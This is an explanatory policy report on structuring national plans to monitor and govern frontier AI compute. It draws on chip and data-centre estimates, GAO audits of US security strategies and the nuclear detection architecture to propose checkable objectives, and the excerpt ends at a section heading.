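# How governments should structure national plans for monitoring and governing frontier AI compute

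## Compute, who owns it and why governments want to monitor it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the hardware that supplies it. A national compute plan is a government-wide document that sets objectives, roles, funding, data use and progress checks for overseeing large-scale AI compute. Governments want to monitor compute because the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of it, and officials can find and count chips and buildings more easily than software or expertise.

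### Chips, data centres and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the many simultaneous calculations that AI requires. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, came out in 2022 at $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates, largely from public records, how much compute exists and who has it. At full load, such a chip needs roughly a kilowatt of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven.

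Developers train AI models on clusters, which are thousands of chips joined by fast networking so that they work as one system. A cluster sits in a data centre, a building or campus with the necessary power and cooling. Instead of owning this hardware, developers can rent time on it from a cloud provider, which keeps the chips and runs customers' work sent over a network. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers that train models at or near the highest current capability, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains.

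Two units with similar names cause confusion. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts single steps of arithmetic and gives the size of a job. FLOP/s, operations per second, gives the speed of a machine. They are related as distance is to speed:

time for a training run = FLOP of the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved)

A hypothetical country has 60 AI data centres and one million AI chips, all of them H100s. An H100's theoretical maximum is about 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If the chips reached 40 per cent of that speed, an assumption for illustration, all one million would finish a run of that size in about a week, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about ten weeks.

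The EU's AI Act singles out models by the total FLOP used to train them, while a 2023 US executive order also set a FLOP/s threshold for computing clusters (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The same chips can usually do both, so a government cannot tell from a chip count which one they are being used for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its models.

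### What makes compute governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but they argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

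A large AI site is detectable because it uses so much electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through permits, company announcements and satellite images, and sometimes infers their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Smaller sites are much harder to find. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI's page *Largest AI Data Center* estimated that its dataset covered only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Part of that gap is deliberate, since the researchers look for the largest sites first. A government that can demand records should achieve better coverage, but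 it cannot get a national total from satellite images alone.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud provider, for example, can cut off a customer. Nobody can withhold a published idea this way. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. But only the party holding the chip has this control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

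Compute can be quantified in H100-equivalents, which express different chips as the number of H100s with the same processing power. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The invented country's million chips could therefore represent very different amounts of compute, depending on the chip model. However, the conversion relies on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* recently reported that in one year the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

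Sastry and colleagues added a fourth property, the concentration of the supply chain, which strengthens the other three. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concluded that international oversight of frontier AI could focus on five to ten very large companies.

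### Who owns compute and who uses it

Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute that chip designers have sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share is its own TPUs.

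Use follows a different pattern. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, whether they owned it or not:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
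| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20.2 million by then, so the five developers used roughly 30 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because the figures are uncertain, but it agrees with Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A data centre's owner and user can also be rivals. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. A compute registry (an official record of who holds how many AI chips and where) that recorded only owners would list those chips under SpaceXAI, even though Anthropic uses them.

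The hardware is also concentrated by country. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to customs and production data that Epoch AI compiled. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so, and their domestic companies may rent compute abroad.

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. That is close to the number of H100-equivalents, because weaker chips offset stronger ones. The computing capacity they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom,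 which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about two million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what all five companies had shipped by the end of 2025.

Computing capacity at the largest single site is growing faster still, and has doubled every seven months since August 2024. New Carlisle is the largest site by power, but Epoch AI names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest by computing capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice New Carlisle's present power. Epoch AI says that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the ranking of the largest sites is less certain than the growth trend. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

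If a country's compute capacity keeps pace with the world's and multiplies by 2.6 in a year, about three fifths of its capacity at the end of that year will be new. A registry that officials completed at the start of the year and did not update would miss that new capacity.

### How the idea of monitoring compute developed

Compute was a minor item when the argument for monitoring AI began. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) complained that governments learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard for a technology that companies deployed so quickly. They wanted public bodies to measure AI continuously, as they do inflation or road traffic. Most of their suggestions concerned research trends, bias in deployed systems and cases of harm. Among possible pilot projects, they suggested that a government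 could track the distribution of inputs such as computing resources, talent and data. They did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information.

Until October 2023, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it publicly. That month, the Biden administration issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of the largest training runs and clusters. Four months later, Sastry and colleagues published a rationale for the policy. They argued that control over compute can improve visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (steering resources toward some uses and users) and enforcement. For visibility, they discussed estimates from public information, compulsory reporting by cloud providers and developers, an international chip registry, and ways to monitor workloads without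 exposing their content. They did not all agree on which of these would be desirable, and they warned about privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power.

The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) has since called for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protections, so that officials know when to restrain development before a dangerous system exists.

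The main doubt about monitoring compute is whether compute will keep indicating which systems matter. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites research that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. A training run too small to attract attention this year could therefore match one that a regulator examined closely two years ago. CNAS answers that advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute. Belfield argues that developers and governments often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, whereas the size of a planned run is known beforehand. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor substitute for testing them. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would lose much of their motivation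 if large training runs stopped being the route to the best models.

### Laws, strategies and plans

A law creates duties and usually penalties for ignoring them, as the EU's AI Act does for developers of large models. A strategy sets out what a government wants and why. In 2025, for example, CNAS urged Washington to make its chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia part of a single AI diplomacy strategy. A plan assigns the work. In the invented country, parliament could pass a law that makes the owners of the 60 data centres report their chips, and ministers could publish a strategy explaining why the reports matter. That would leave the plan to settle which office receives the reports, how many people it hires to read them, and when it must have the first complete count.

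It is unclear whether any government has published a single plan covering all compute oversight. Ansari's policy survey describes separate instruments: the EU's thresholds, the revoked US order and US export controls, and the UK's voluntary testing agreements with developers. Officials in all three jurisdictions rely on compute figures that companies report themselves. The survey mentions no overarching plan, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Ansari was examining the technical assumptions behind the rules rather than looking for plans, and the survey doesn't cover most countries.

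The drafters of such a plan have to settle five things:

- objectives, meaning what the government wants to know or control, and for which chips, sites and training runs
- roles, including a lead body that answers for the plan as a whole
- funding, for staff and equipment as well as for the costs that reporting puts on companies
- data use, or who may see the information, for which decisions, and under what protection
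- programme monitoring, which means checking whether the plan itself is making progress, as opposed to compute monitoring, the observation of chips, data centres and what they are used for

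## What auditors found when they evaluated national security plans

Auditors judge governments' security plans by mostly the same criteria. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published six desirable characteristics of a national strategy. In 2008 it applied a list of four requirements to the nuclear detection architecture, the US system of programmes for detecting smuggled nuclear material. The office that coordinated this system had to plan for dozens of programmes it did not run, with detectors that often could not distinguish a threat from a harmless shipment. A lead body for AI compute would probably face both problems.

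### Six characteristics of a national strategy

Between July 2002 and February 2003, the Bush administration issued seven national strategies that dealt wholly or partly with terrorism. A House subcommittee asked GAO what an effective national strategy should contain and whether these seven contained it. No common standard existed. Congress had prescribed the contents of only two of the seven, and the two statutes required different things.

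GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2004) therefore uses its own list, which the auditors compiled from those statutes, a 1993 law that requires federal agencies to set goals and report on them, White House budget office guidance, the work of three national commissions, and general writing on strategic planning. They kept the items that had support in law or executive guidance and that other sources cited often. They described the list as a first effort that might change.

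The auditors then read each strategy and gave it one of three ratings on each characteristic. A strategy "addresses" a characteristic if it explicitly cites all of its elements, even in little detail. It "partially addresses" one if it cites some of the elements. It "does not address" the characteristic if it cites none, or if its references are too vague to count. Team members checked one another's ratings, and GAO colleagues who knew the strategies from earlier audits checked them again.

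| Characteristic | What the strategy should set out | Addresses | Partially addresses | Does not address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Why officials wrote it, what it covers and how they developed it | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | The problem and its causes, the threats and vulnerabilities, and the quality of the data | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures | The desired results, the steps towards them, priorities, milestones and measures | 0 | 7 | 0 |
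| Resources, investments and risk management | What it will cost, who pays and where the money should go | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who leads, who supports and how agencies settle disputes | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Integration and implementation | How it relates to other strategies and to the plans of the agencies that do the work | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Only seven of the 42 ratings were "addresses", the top rating, and four of those were for describing the problem. No strategy fully covered goals, resources or implementation. None estimated its overall cost or the cost of any single goal. The Money Laundering strategy listed more priorities than agencies could achieve in a reasonable time and did not rank them. Two strategies often gave tasks to "the United States" without naming an agency. The Homeland Security strategy did best and was the only one to earn the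 top rating for roles, although it assigned many duties to a department that did not yet exist.

The ratings are coarse. Of the 42 ratings, 26 are "partially addresses," a category that GAO acknowledged covered both strategies with most of the elements and strategies with only a few. The experts GAO consulted disagreed on how much detail a national strategy should contain. GAO thought it reasonable for the National Security Strategy, the broadest of the seven, to contain fewer specifics than the others.

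GAO's public ratings also could not take account of the classified version of the strategy on weapons of mass destruction, which had more about who was responsible for what. Public ratings of a compute plan would have the same limitation if the government kept part of the plan secret. For classified risk assessments, GAO suggested that the public version at least describe the analysis in broad terms.

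### Nuclear detection from 2002 to 2012

In October 2002 GAO told Congress that the country needed a comprehensive plan for installing radiation detectors at its borders. In April 2005 President Bush created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and directed it to develop a global detection architecture with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. The architecture had layers abroad, at the US border and inside the country. DNDO was responsible for the domestic layers, while the three departments kept their own overseas programmes, many of which were older than DNDO.

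DNDO began with an inventory, which it completed in October 2005. It also looked for routes that a smuggler could use without passing a detector, and found three that mattered most: the land border between official crossings, small boats, and private aircraft arriving from abroad. By June 2008 it had identified 74 federal programmes. Agencies had budgeted about $2.8 billion for them in fiscal year 2007, according to GAO's *Nuclear Detection* (2008):

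| Layer | Budget, fiscal year 2007 | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | $1.1 billion | 28 |
| US border | $221 million | 9 |
| Inside the United States | $918 million | 16 |
| Cross-cutting, such as research and technical support | $577 million | 34 |

The programmes in the table add up to 87 because some served more than one layer. DNDO therefore knew what existed, what it cost and where the main gaps were. It had also started pilot projects to close the gaps. But it had no overall plan for getting from the existing system to a more complete one, and it did not know what closing the gaps would cost. GAO recommended that DHS write a strategic plan with the three other departments. The plan should:

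- clearly define the objectives
- identify roles and responsibilities for meeting each objective
- identify the funding necessary to achieve the objectives
- employ monitoring mechanisms to determine progress and identify needed improvements

The last item refers to programme monitoring, which means tracking whether the plan is making progress. Scanning every truck at the border would not necessarily show a government whether it was.

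DNDO agreed with the recommendation but had no such plan by December 2008. GAO's *Nuclear Detection* (2009) also examined the joint annual review of the architecture, which Congress had required the departments to produce and which might have served part of the same purpose. DNDO had used the review to collect programme and budget figures from all the departments. Officials at Defense, Energy and State told the auditors that they used it mainly as a status report and based their budget requests on their own departments' missions. Nobody used the combined figures to check whether money was going to the most serious gaps.

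DHS objected that GAO had not given DNDO enough credit for its planning, and pointed to more than 4,000 pages of documents it had supplied. GAO replied that these pages contained DNDO's analysis of the gaps but not a plan with clear goals, time frames and costs. The department's best example, a strategy for small boats, covered only one of the three gaps.

Eighteen months later there was still no plan. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2010) reports that DHS officials told the auditors DNDO had concentrated on official crossings and major seaports because a 2006 port security law had set deadlines for scanning cargo. They also mentioned the hard decisions involved in covering the areas between these sites. The 2010 edition of the annual review described no process for using the review to guide budgets.

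The plan, which DNDO issued in December 2010, assigned roles to each department. Energy, for example, led several efforts to improve detection abroad, and DHS led detection at the border. But GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2011) found that neither the plan nor the latest annual review identified the funding needed to meet the objectives or included monitoring mechanisms. DHS had met the first two requirements and promised to meet the others in an implementation plan by the end of 2011.

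The implementation plan, published in April 2012, contained performance measures, a way of tracking progress, and budgets up to fiscal year 2017, although the figures for individual programmes covered only the first two years. GAO therefore marked its recommendation from *Nuclear Detection* (2008) as "Closed – Implemented". But the plan covered only programmes that DHS led or carried out, which excluded the Department of Energy, the source of 62 per cent of the money budgeted in 2007. GAO had asked for funding and monitoring across the whole architecture, so it read its own recommendation generously when it closed it.

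The gaps remained after the recommendation was marked "implemented". In July 2012, three months after the implementation plan, GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012) found that DHS had made significant progress towards scanning nearly all trucks and shipping containers entering through border crossings and seaports, but still had trouble developing a similar capability for railcars, air cargo and commercial aviation. GAO had described the same strengths and weaknesses in 2010, before the plan existed. Three months was too short for the new documents to change much, so the remaining gaps are not evidence that they failed. But "implemented" meant only that DHS had produced the documents.

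### Why progress was slow

DNDO had no authority over the programmes of other departments, and its own department, DHS, had budgeted only 24 per cent of the 2007 total. DNDO could collect figures and offer advice, but it could not move another department's money from a well-protected route to an unprotected one. GAO wanted the departments to compare their combined spending with agreed priorities and look for duplication, but it did not propose that the other departments give up control of their programmes.

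Disagreements within a department could also delay work. At Dulles International Airport near Washington, international and domestic cargo left through a single gate. One DHS agency was responsible for checking international cargo for radiation and another for checking domestic cargo for explosives. Radiation screening could not start until September 2008, after the two agencies had agreed that the first could scan all the cargo.

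DNDO's staffing made long-term planning harder. Most people in the office that designed the architecture were contractors or on loan from other agencies. This gave DNDO expertise it lacked, but staff on loan returned to their agencies after a fairly short time, and some of their posts then stayed vacant. Officials told GAO that the turnover could weaken the office's knowledge of its past work. A compute office would be tempted to borrow staff too, because few people in government understand AI chips and data centres.

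DNDO also began pilot projects without deciding what would count as success. In Puget Sound, near Seattle, it started a three-year trial of radiation detection on small boats with the Coast Guard and 15 state, tribal and local agencies. It set no criteria for extending the trial to other ports, had no list of which ports would come next, and had not estimated the total cost. It expected local agencies to apply for federal grants once the pilot ended. One sheriff told GAO that his department would stop the work if it lost the money to maintain the equipment. In 2010 DHS officials reported that early feedback from participants was positive, but without criteria this feedback could not show whether the trial was worth extending. If officials in the invented country tried out location verification (a check that a chip is where its owner says it is) at five of the 60 data centres, they would need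 to decide beforehand what result would justify extending it to the other 55.

The detectors had faults that no plan could remove. The standard monitors at US borders could sense radiation but could not distinguish plutonium or uranium from ceramic tiles, fertiliser or bananas. Patients recently treated for cancer could also set them off. Inspectors call these nuisance alarms, and each one takes time to resolve. The monitors could also miss real dangers. At one foreign seaport, a container holding a radioactive source passed through undetected because scrap metal shielded it. Highly enriched uranium, one of the most worrying materials, is among the hardest to detect because it gives off relatively little radiation.

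Nuisance alarms would matter for compute because real violations are likely to be rare compared with the number of chips. Suppose smugglers have removed 100 of the invented country's one million chips, and an automated location check catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. The check would produce about 5,100 alerts, of which only one in 51 would be real. If each alert took an hour to investigate, following up a single round of checks would take one person about three years of full-time work. These error rates are illustrative, but a plan that budgets for the checking system and not for the staff who investigate its alerts will underestimate the cost in much the same way.

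DNDO responded to the weaknesses of its detectors with a more advanced monitor that was supposed to identify the source of the radiation. GAO estimated that each one would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for the existing type, and the whole deployment programme about $2 billion. The auditors found that DNDO had tested the new monitors with biased methods that made them look better than they were. DHS scaled back the project in February 2010 after spending more than $224 million, not counting much of the testing.

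DNDO had meant to install most of these monitors at official crossings, which already had detectors. GAO argued that this drew attention away from the three gaps, and that DHS might have spent less on the monitors if it had had a strategic plan. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. DNDO had identified the gaps in 2005, before most of the spending. A plan could still have added an agreed order of priorities that other departments could have held DNDO to.

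### Two audits of cybersecurity programmes

GAO still uses the six characteristics. In *Cybersecurity* (2024), it applied them to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 and its July implementation plan. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, wrote both. Together, the documents addressed four of the six characteristics and partially addressed the other two. They lacked cost estimates and performance measures tied to outcomes.

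The office's staff told GAO that it was not yet realistic to develop outcome measures or estimate the cost of the whole strategy. GAO accepted that some initiatives might not need a cost estimate but thought the expensive ones did. GAO's 2004 review gave the 2003 cyberspace strategy only one top rating, so the newer documents are clearly more complete, though part of the improvement comes from GAO now scoring a strategy together with its implementation plan. Cost estimates and outcome measures were still missing 20 years later.

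The UK's National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, found related problems in a five-year cybersecurity programme (*Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme*, 2019). The Cabinet Office, the department in charge, had launched the programme without first producing a business case. About a third of the planned funding for the first two years, £169 million, then went to other national security priorities, partly as a loan. Unlike most of the US strategies, the programme had a budget from the start, but this did not protect its money from more urgent demands. A compute office should expect similar pressure whenever a more visible threat appears, so its plan should specify who may move its funds and what work would stop as a result.

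### Does a more complete plan work better?

GAO's ratings measure whether the elements of a plan are present, not how good they are. A strategy can address a characteristic without giving details, so a vague document can outscore a specific one. The invented country's ministry could write a compute plan that mentions every element under resources, promise in it to balance risks against costs, and give no figures. On a strict reading, that plan would earn the top rating. A plan that listed the cost of every inspector and server but omitted risk management would earn only "partially addresses", even though it would be far more useful to a finance ministry.

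GAO acknowledged this limit, writing that the real measure of the strategies would be how far they helped decision-makers allocate resources and balance security against other priorities. But it did not test whether higher-rated strategies led to better results. Such a test would be hard. In the nuclear case, for example, serious attempts to smuggle weapons material are rare, or at least rarely discovered. Between 1993 and 2006, the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed 1,080 incidents of trafficking and other unauthorised activity with nuclear and radioactive materials worldwide, of which only 18 involved material usable in a nuclear weapon.

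GAO also noted that most known seizures of weapons-usable material had come from police investigations, not from detectors at borders. A year without a seizure at a US port could mean that the detectors deterred smugglers, that they failed to detect them, or that nobody tried. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* also described measuring the architecture's success and the value of further investment in it as a challenge.

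The history of the architecture offers mixed evidence on whether planning helps. The evidence in favour comes from work at foreign borders. In 2005, GAO found that Defense, Energy and State did not coordinate this work. The monitors State had installed in more than 20 countries could not detect neutrons, so they were worse at finding plutonium than those the other two departments used. The government later produced a plan for all its anti-smuggling work abroad. Agencies merged duplicate programmes, and GAO reported that coordination had improved, though it remained a concern. GAO did not establish how much the plan contributed to these changes.

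However, DHS did some of its most successful work without an overall plan. By June 2010, six months before the strategic plan, it had installed more than 1,400 of the 2,100 monitors it wanted, and its officials said it scanned nearly all cargo entering through land borders and major seaports. It had a deployment plan for the monitors, though, and the law set deadlines. This suggests that a narrow plan with a legal deadline can get equipment installed quickly. DHS did much less on routes the deadlines didn't cover, and its officials recognised that better detection on one route might send smugglers to another.

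Broader evidence comes from research on organisations. In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 empirical studies of public and private organisations, using a random-effects model, which allows the true relationship to differ between studies. On average, they found a positive, statistically significant relationship between planning and performance, which they described as moderate. It held in both sectors, and inside and outside the United States. It was strongest when researchers measured planning by how formal it was, and when they measured performance by whether an organisation achieved its goals.

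This supports the view that planning is worth the effort, but it is limited evidence for a national compute plan. A correlation cannot show that planning caused the better performance, because well-run organisations with stable budgets may find it easier both to write plans and to meet their goals. The studies also concerned organisations that largely control their own staff and money, whereas DNDO had to plan for departments it could not direct. A compute office would have to plan for companies as well.

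*The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994), by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, is the best-known case against formal planning. He argued that planners break a problem into parts and schedule the work, whereas a good strategy comes from combining information and learning from what happens. He thought formal planning rests on three mistaken assumptions: that planners can predict the conditions the plan will face, that they can make strategy at a distance from the people who do the work, and that a formal procedure can produce new ideas. He still thought planners were useful for analysing options and working out the consequences of a strategy that others had formed.

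The meta-analysis and Mintzberg's argument can both be right, because an organisation can benefit on average from setting goals and assigning work, and still do badly if it treats its first forecast as fixed. Mintzberg's point about prediction applies especially to compute, because a plan that depends on today's chips and training methods may be out of date before agencies finish carrying it out. His point about distance applies too, since engineers at cloud providers know far more than most officials about how customers use chips. Both objections are reasons to revise the plan often and involve the people who hold the information, but not to leave out objectives, roles, funding or programme monitoring.

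GAO's list therefore works best as a first test. If a compute plan names no lead body or gives no costs, an auditor can report a serious fault without knowing much about AI. Even when a plan has every element, the auditor still has to check whether its objectives are right, its costs are realistic, and anyone has changed a decision because of it. The annual review of nuclear detection would have failed that last check in both 2009 and 2010, even though every department contributed to it.

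### How far the nuclear comparison applies to compute

The organisational lessons apply well to compute. Responsibility for it is likely to be split among ministries for industry, trade, energy and security, each with its own budget and mission. An office in one of them could list the programmes fairly quickly, as DNDO did, but might be unable to change any of them.

The objects being monitored are less similar. Undeclared plutonium in a container is a violation because smuggling nuclear material is a crime, but 10,000 AI chips in a data centre usually belong to a lawful business. Whether the chips are a problem depends on who owns them, who uses them, what they are running and what the law requires the company to report. A compute plan must therefore define what officials are looking for in much more detail than a plan for finding smuggled uranium.

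Private ownership limits what a government can do without consent. Federal officers already had the power to inspect vehicles and cargo at border crossings, so DHS could install its monitors there. But by 2010 it was still in the early stages of finding a workable way to screen the roughly 4,800 loaded railcars that entered from Canada and Mexico each day. DHS officials told GAO that rail companies resisted anything that might slow their trains, and that the companies typically owned the land where screening stations would have to go. Most compute monitoring would be more like screening railcars than road traffic, because companies own the data centres and hold the records of what runs in them.

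The third difference is time. After GAO's recommendation, DHS took 29 months to produce a strategic plan and 45 months to add the missing funding and monitoring for its own programmes. The physical properties of uranium and plutonium did not change in that time. But if the computing capacity that AI chip designers sell each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 32-fold in 45 months, and many of the chips that the first draft covered would be several generations old.

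Compute has one advantage for auditors over nuclear smuggling, which leaves few traces. Chips and data centres exist in large numbers, and companies keep records of them. Officials can learn something useful by checking what share of known chips appears in a registry, even if they never catch a violator.

| Feature | Nuclear detection | AI compute | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of work | Four departments ran most programmes, and DNDO had no authority over the other three | Several ministries and regulators would probably share the work | Yes |
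| Staff | Most of the architecture office consisted of contractors and staff on loan | Government has few specialists and may borrow them | Yes |
| False alarms | Harmless cargo and medical patients set off detectors | Faulty records or checks could flag honest owners | Yes, though the error rates are unknown |
| Evasion | Smugglers could switch to small boats or unwatched land borders | Users could move to smaller sites or rent chips abroad | Yes |
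| Legal status | Possession without permission is usually a violation | Owning and using chips is normally lawful | No |
| Ownership | Officials controlled many of the inspection points, though not the railways | Companies own most chips, sites and records | Only for the railways |
| Pace of change | The materials stay the same, and equipment takes years to install | Chip sales grow and products change within months | No |
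| Evidence of success | Known cases are rare, so results are hard to measure | Officials can count chips and sites, but harm prevented is still hard to measure | In part |

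## Setting objectives and deciding which compute is covered

Owning AI chips is usually lawful, so officials learn little just from finding them. A government must therefore state in its compute plan what it wants to know or control before it specifies who collects which data. The objective also determines which hardware the plan has to cover. To catch smugglers, a government must account for individual chips, but it can ignore most small sites if it wants to know who could train a frontier model.

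### Turning a concern into an objective

"Someone could train a dangerous model without our knowledge" is a reasonable concern, but an auditor cannot check it. Drafters can make it checkable by asking what the government would do with the information. Suppose it would ask the developer for safety tests before the training run ends. Officials would then need to know which developers have access to enough chips, and they would need to know it well within the length of a run, which may be three months. The objective could read:

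- By the end of the year, the lead body can name the owner, operator and main users of every site that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.
- It updates this list every month.
- When inspectors visit a random sample of the sites, they find computing capacity within 25 per cent of the recorded figure.

Auditors can test all three statements, and can look for missing sites by comparing the list with electricity records. They could not test a promise to "improve visibility of frontier compute", because almost any activity would fulfil it. The 25 per cent margin is loose because an error of that size rarely puts a site in the wrong class. The thresholds in current laws mostly differ by a factor of ten or more.

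### Five candidate objectives

The speeds and margins below are working judgements, which a government would have to adjust to its own laws.

| Objective | What officials must know | How fast | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know who can train frontier models | Large sites, their capacity, owners and users | Monthly, and before a new site opens | Capacity within about 25 per cent, with no large site missing |
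| Stop illegal diversion of chips | The identity, owner and location of each controlled chip | Within days of a sale or transfer | Individual chips |
| Enforce developers' safety duties | Which models cross a legal threshold, and their test results | Before training or release, depending on the law | Training FLOP, with most care near the threshold |
| Secure sites | Where valuable models are stored and how well companies protect them | Immediately after a breach, yearly otherwise | Each site's defences, with little need for chip counts |
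| Keep the option to slow or redirect development | Nearly all large capacity, what it is doing and how to stop it | Within days, or hours in an emergency | Nearly complete coverage |

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, came close to the objective of knowing who can train frontier models. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of the most powerful models separately had to report current and planned training. Together, the two duties would have told officials about both cluster owners and developers that only rented clusters.

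Detecting chip diversion requires a much more precise count. In the invented country, a count that is 99 per cent accurate leaves 10,000 chips unexplained. Those chips hardly matter to someone looking for sites able to train frontier models, but they could have been smuggled in a large operation. Public information is far less accurate. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report, using Epoch AI's data, that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. To close such gaps, Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identifier, recording each transfer, and auditing chips at random.

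Chip records do little to help enforce developers' safety duties, because those duties apply to models. Officials need to know how much compute went into each model and the results of its safety tests. Belfield suggests that developers first give advance notice of large training runs and later submit a written case that each run is acceptably safe, similar to what nuclear plants must provide. Officials would also need a way to check what developers report. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical way to confirm a reported FLOP figure or find a run that a developer left out.

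Site security mainly concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying for the training. RAND, a US research institute, defines five levels of protection. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it. A site with few chips can hold a copy of the weights, so a rule based on the size of a site could miss it.

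Slowing or redirecting development is the most demanding option for a government. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that authorities might need powers to restrict training, inference and post-training, the further work that improves a model after its main training run. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours preparing for a halt. They also rated how ready each monitoring and control technique was. They found no technological hurdles to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls there, but location verification built into chips and monitoring through chips or software lacked even working prototypes. They gave a middle rating to deciding which data centres need monitoring, meaning they expected that decision to take significant effort.

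This last objective requires nearly complete coverage because developers could move restricted work to any large cluster that officials missed. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping known sites within the rules, controlling newly made chips, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that as dangerous models need less compute, finding hidden capacity is the first of these tasks to become unworkable, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

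A government does not need to adopt all five objectives. Identifying who can train frontier models is a sensible start because the resulting list also supports safety enforcement and any later restriction. Tracking chip diversion requires separate, more detailed records, which a country without export controls may have little reason to keep.

### Promoting the industry and overseeing it

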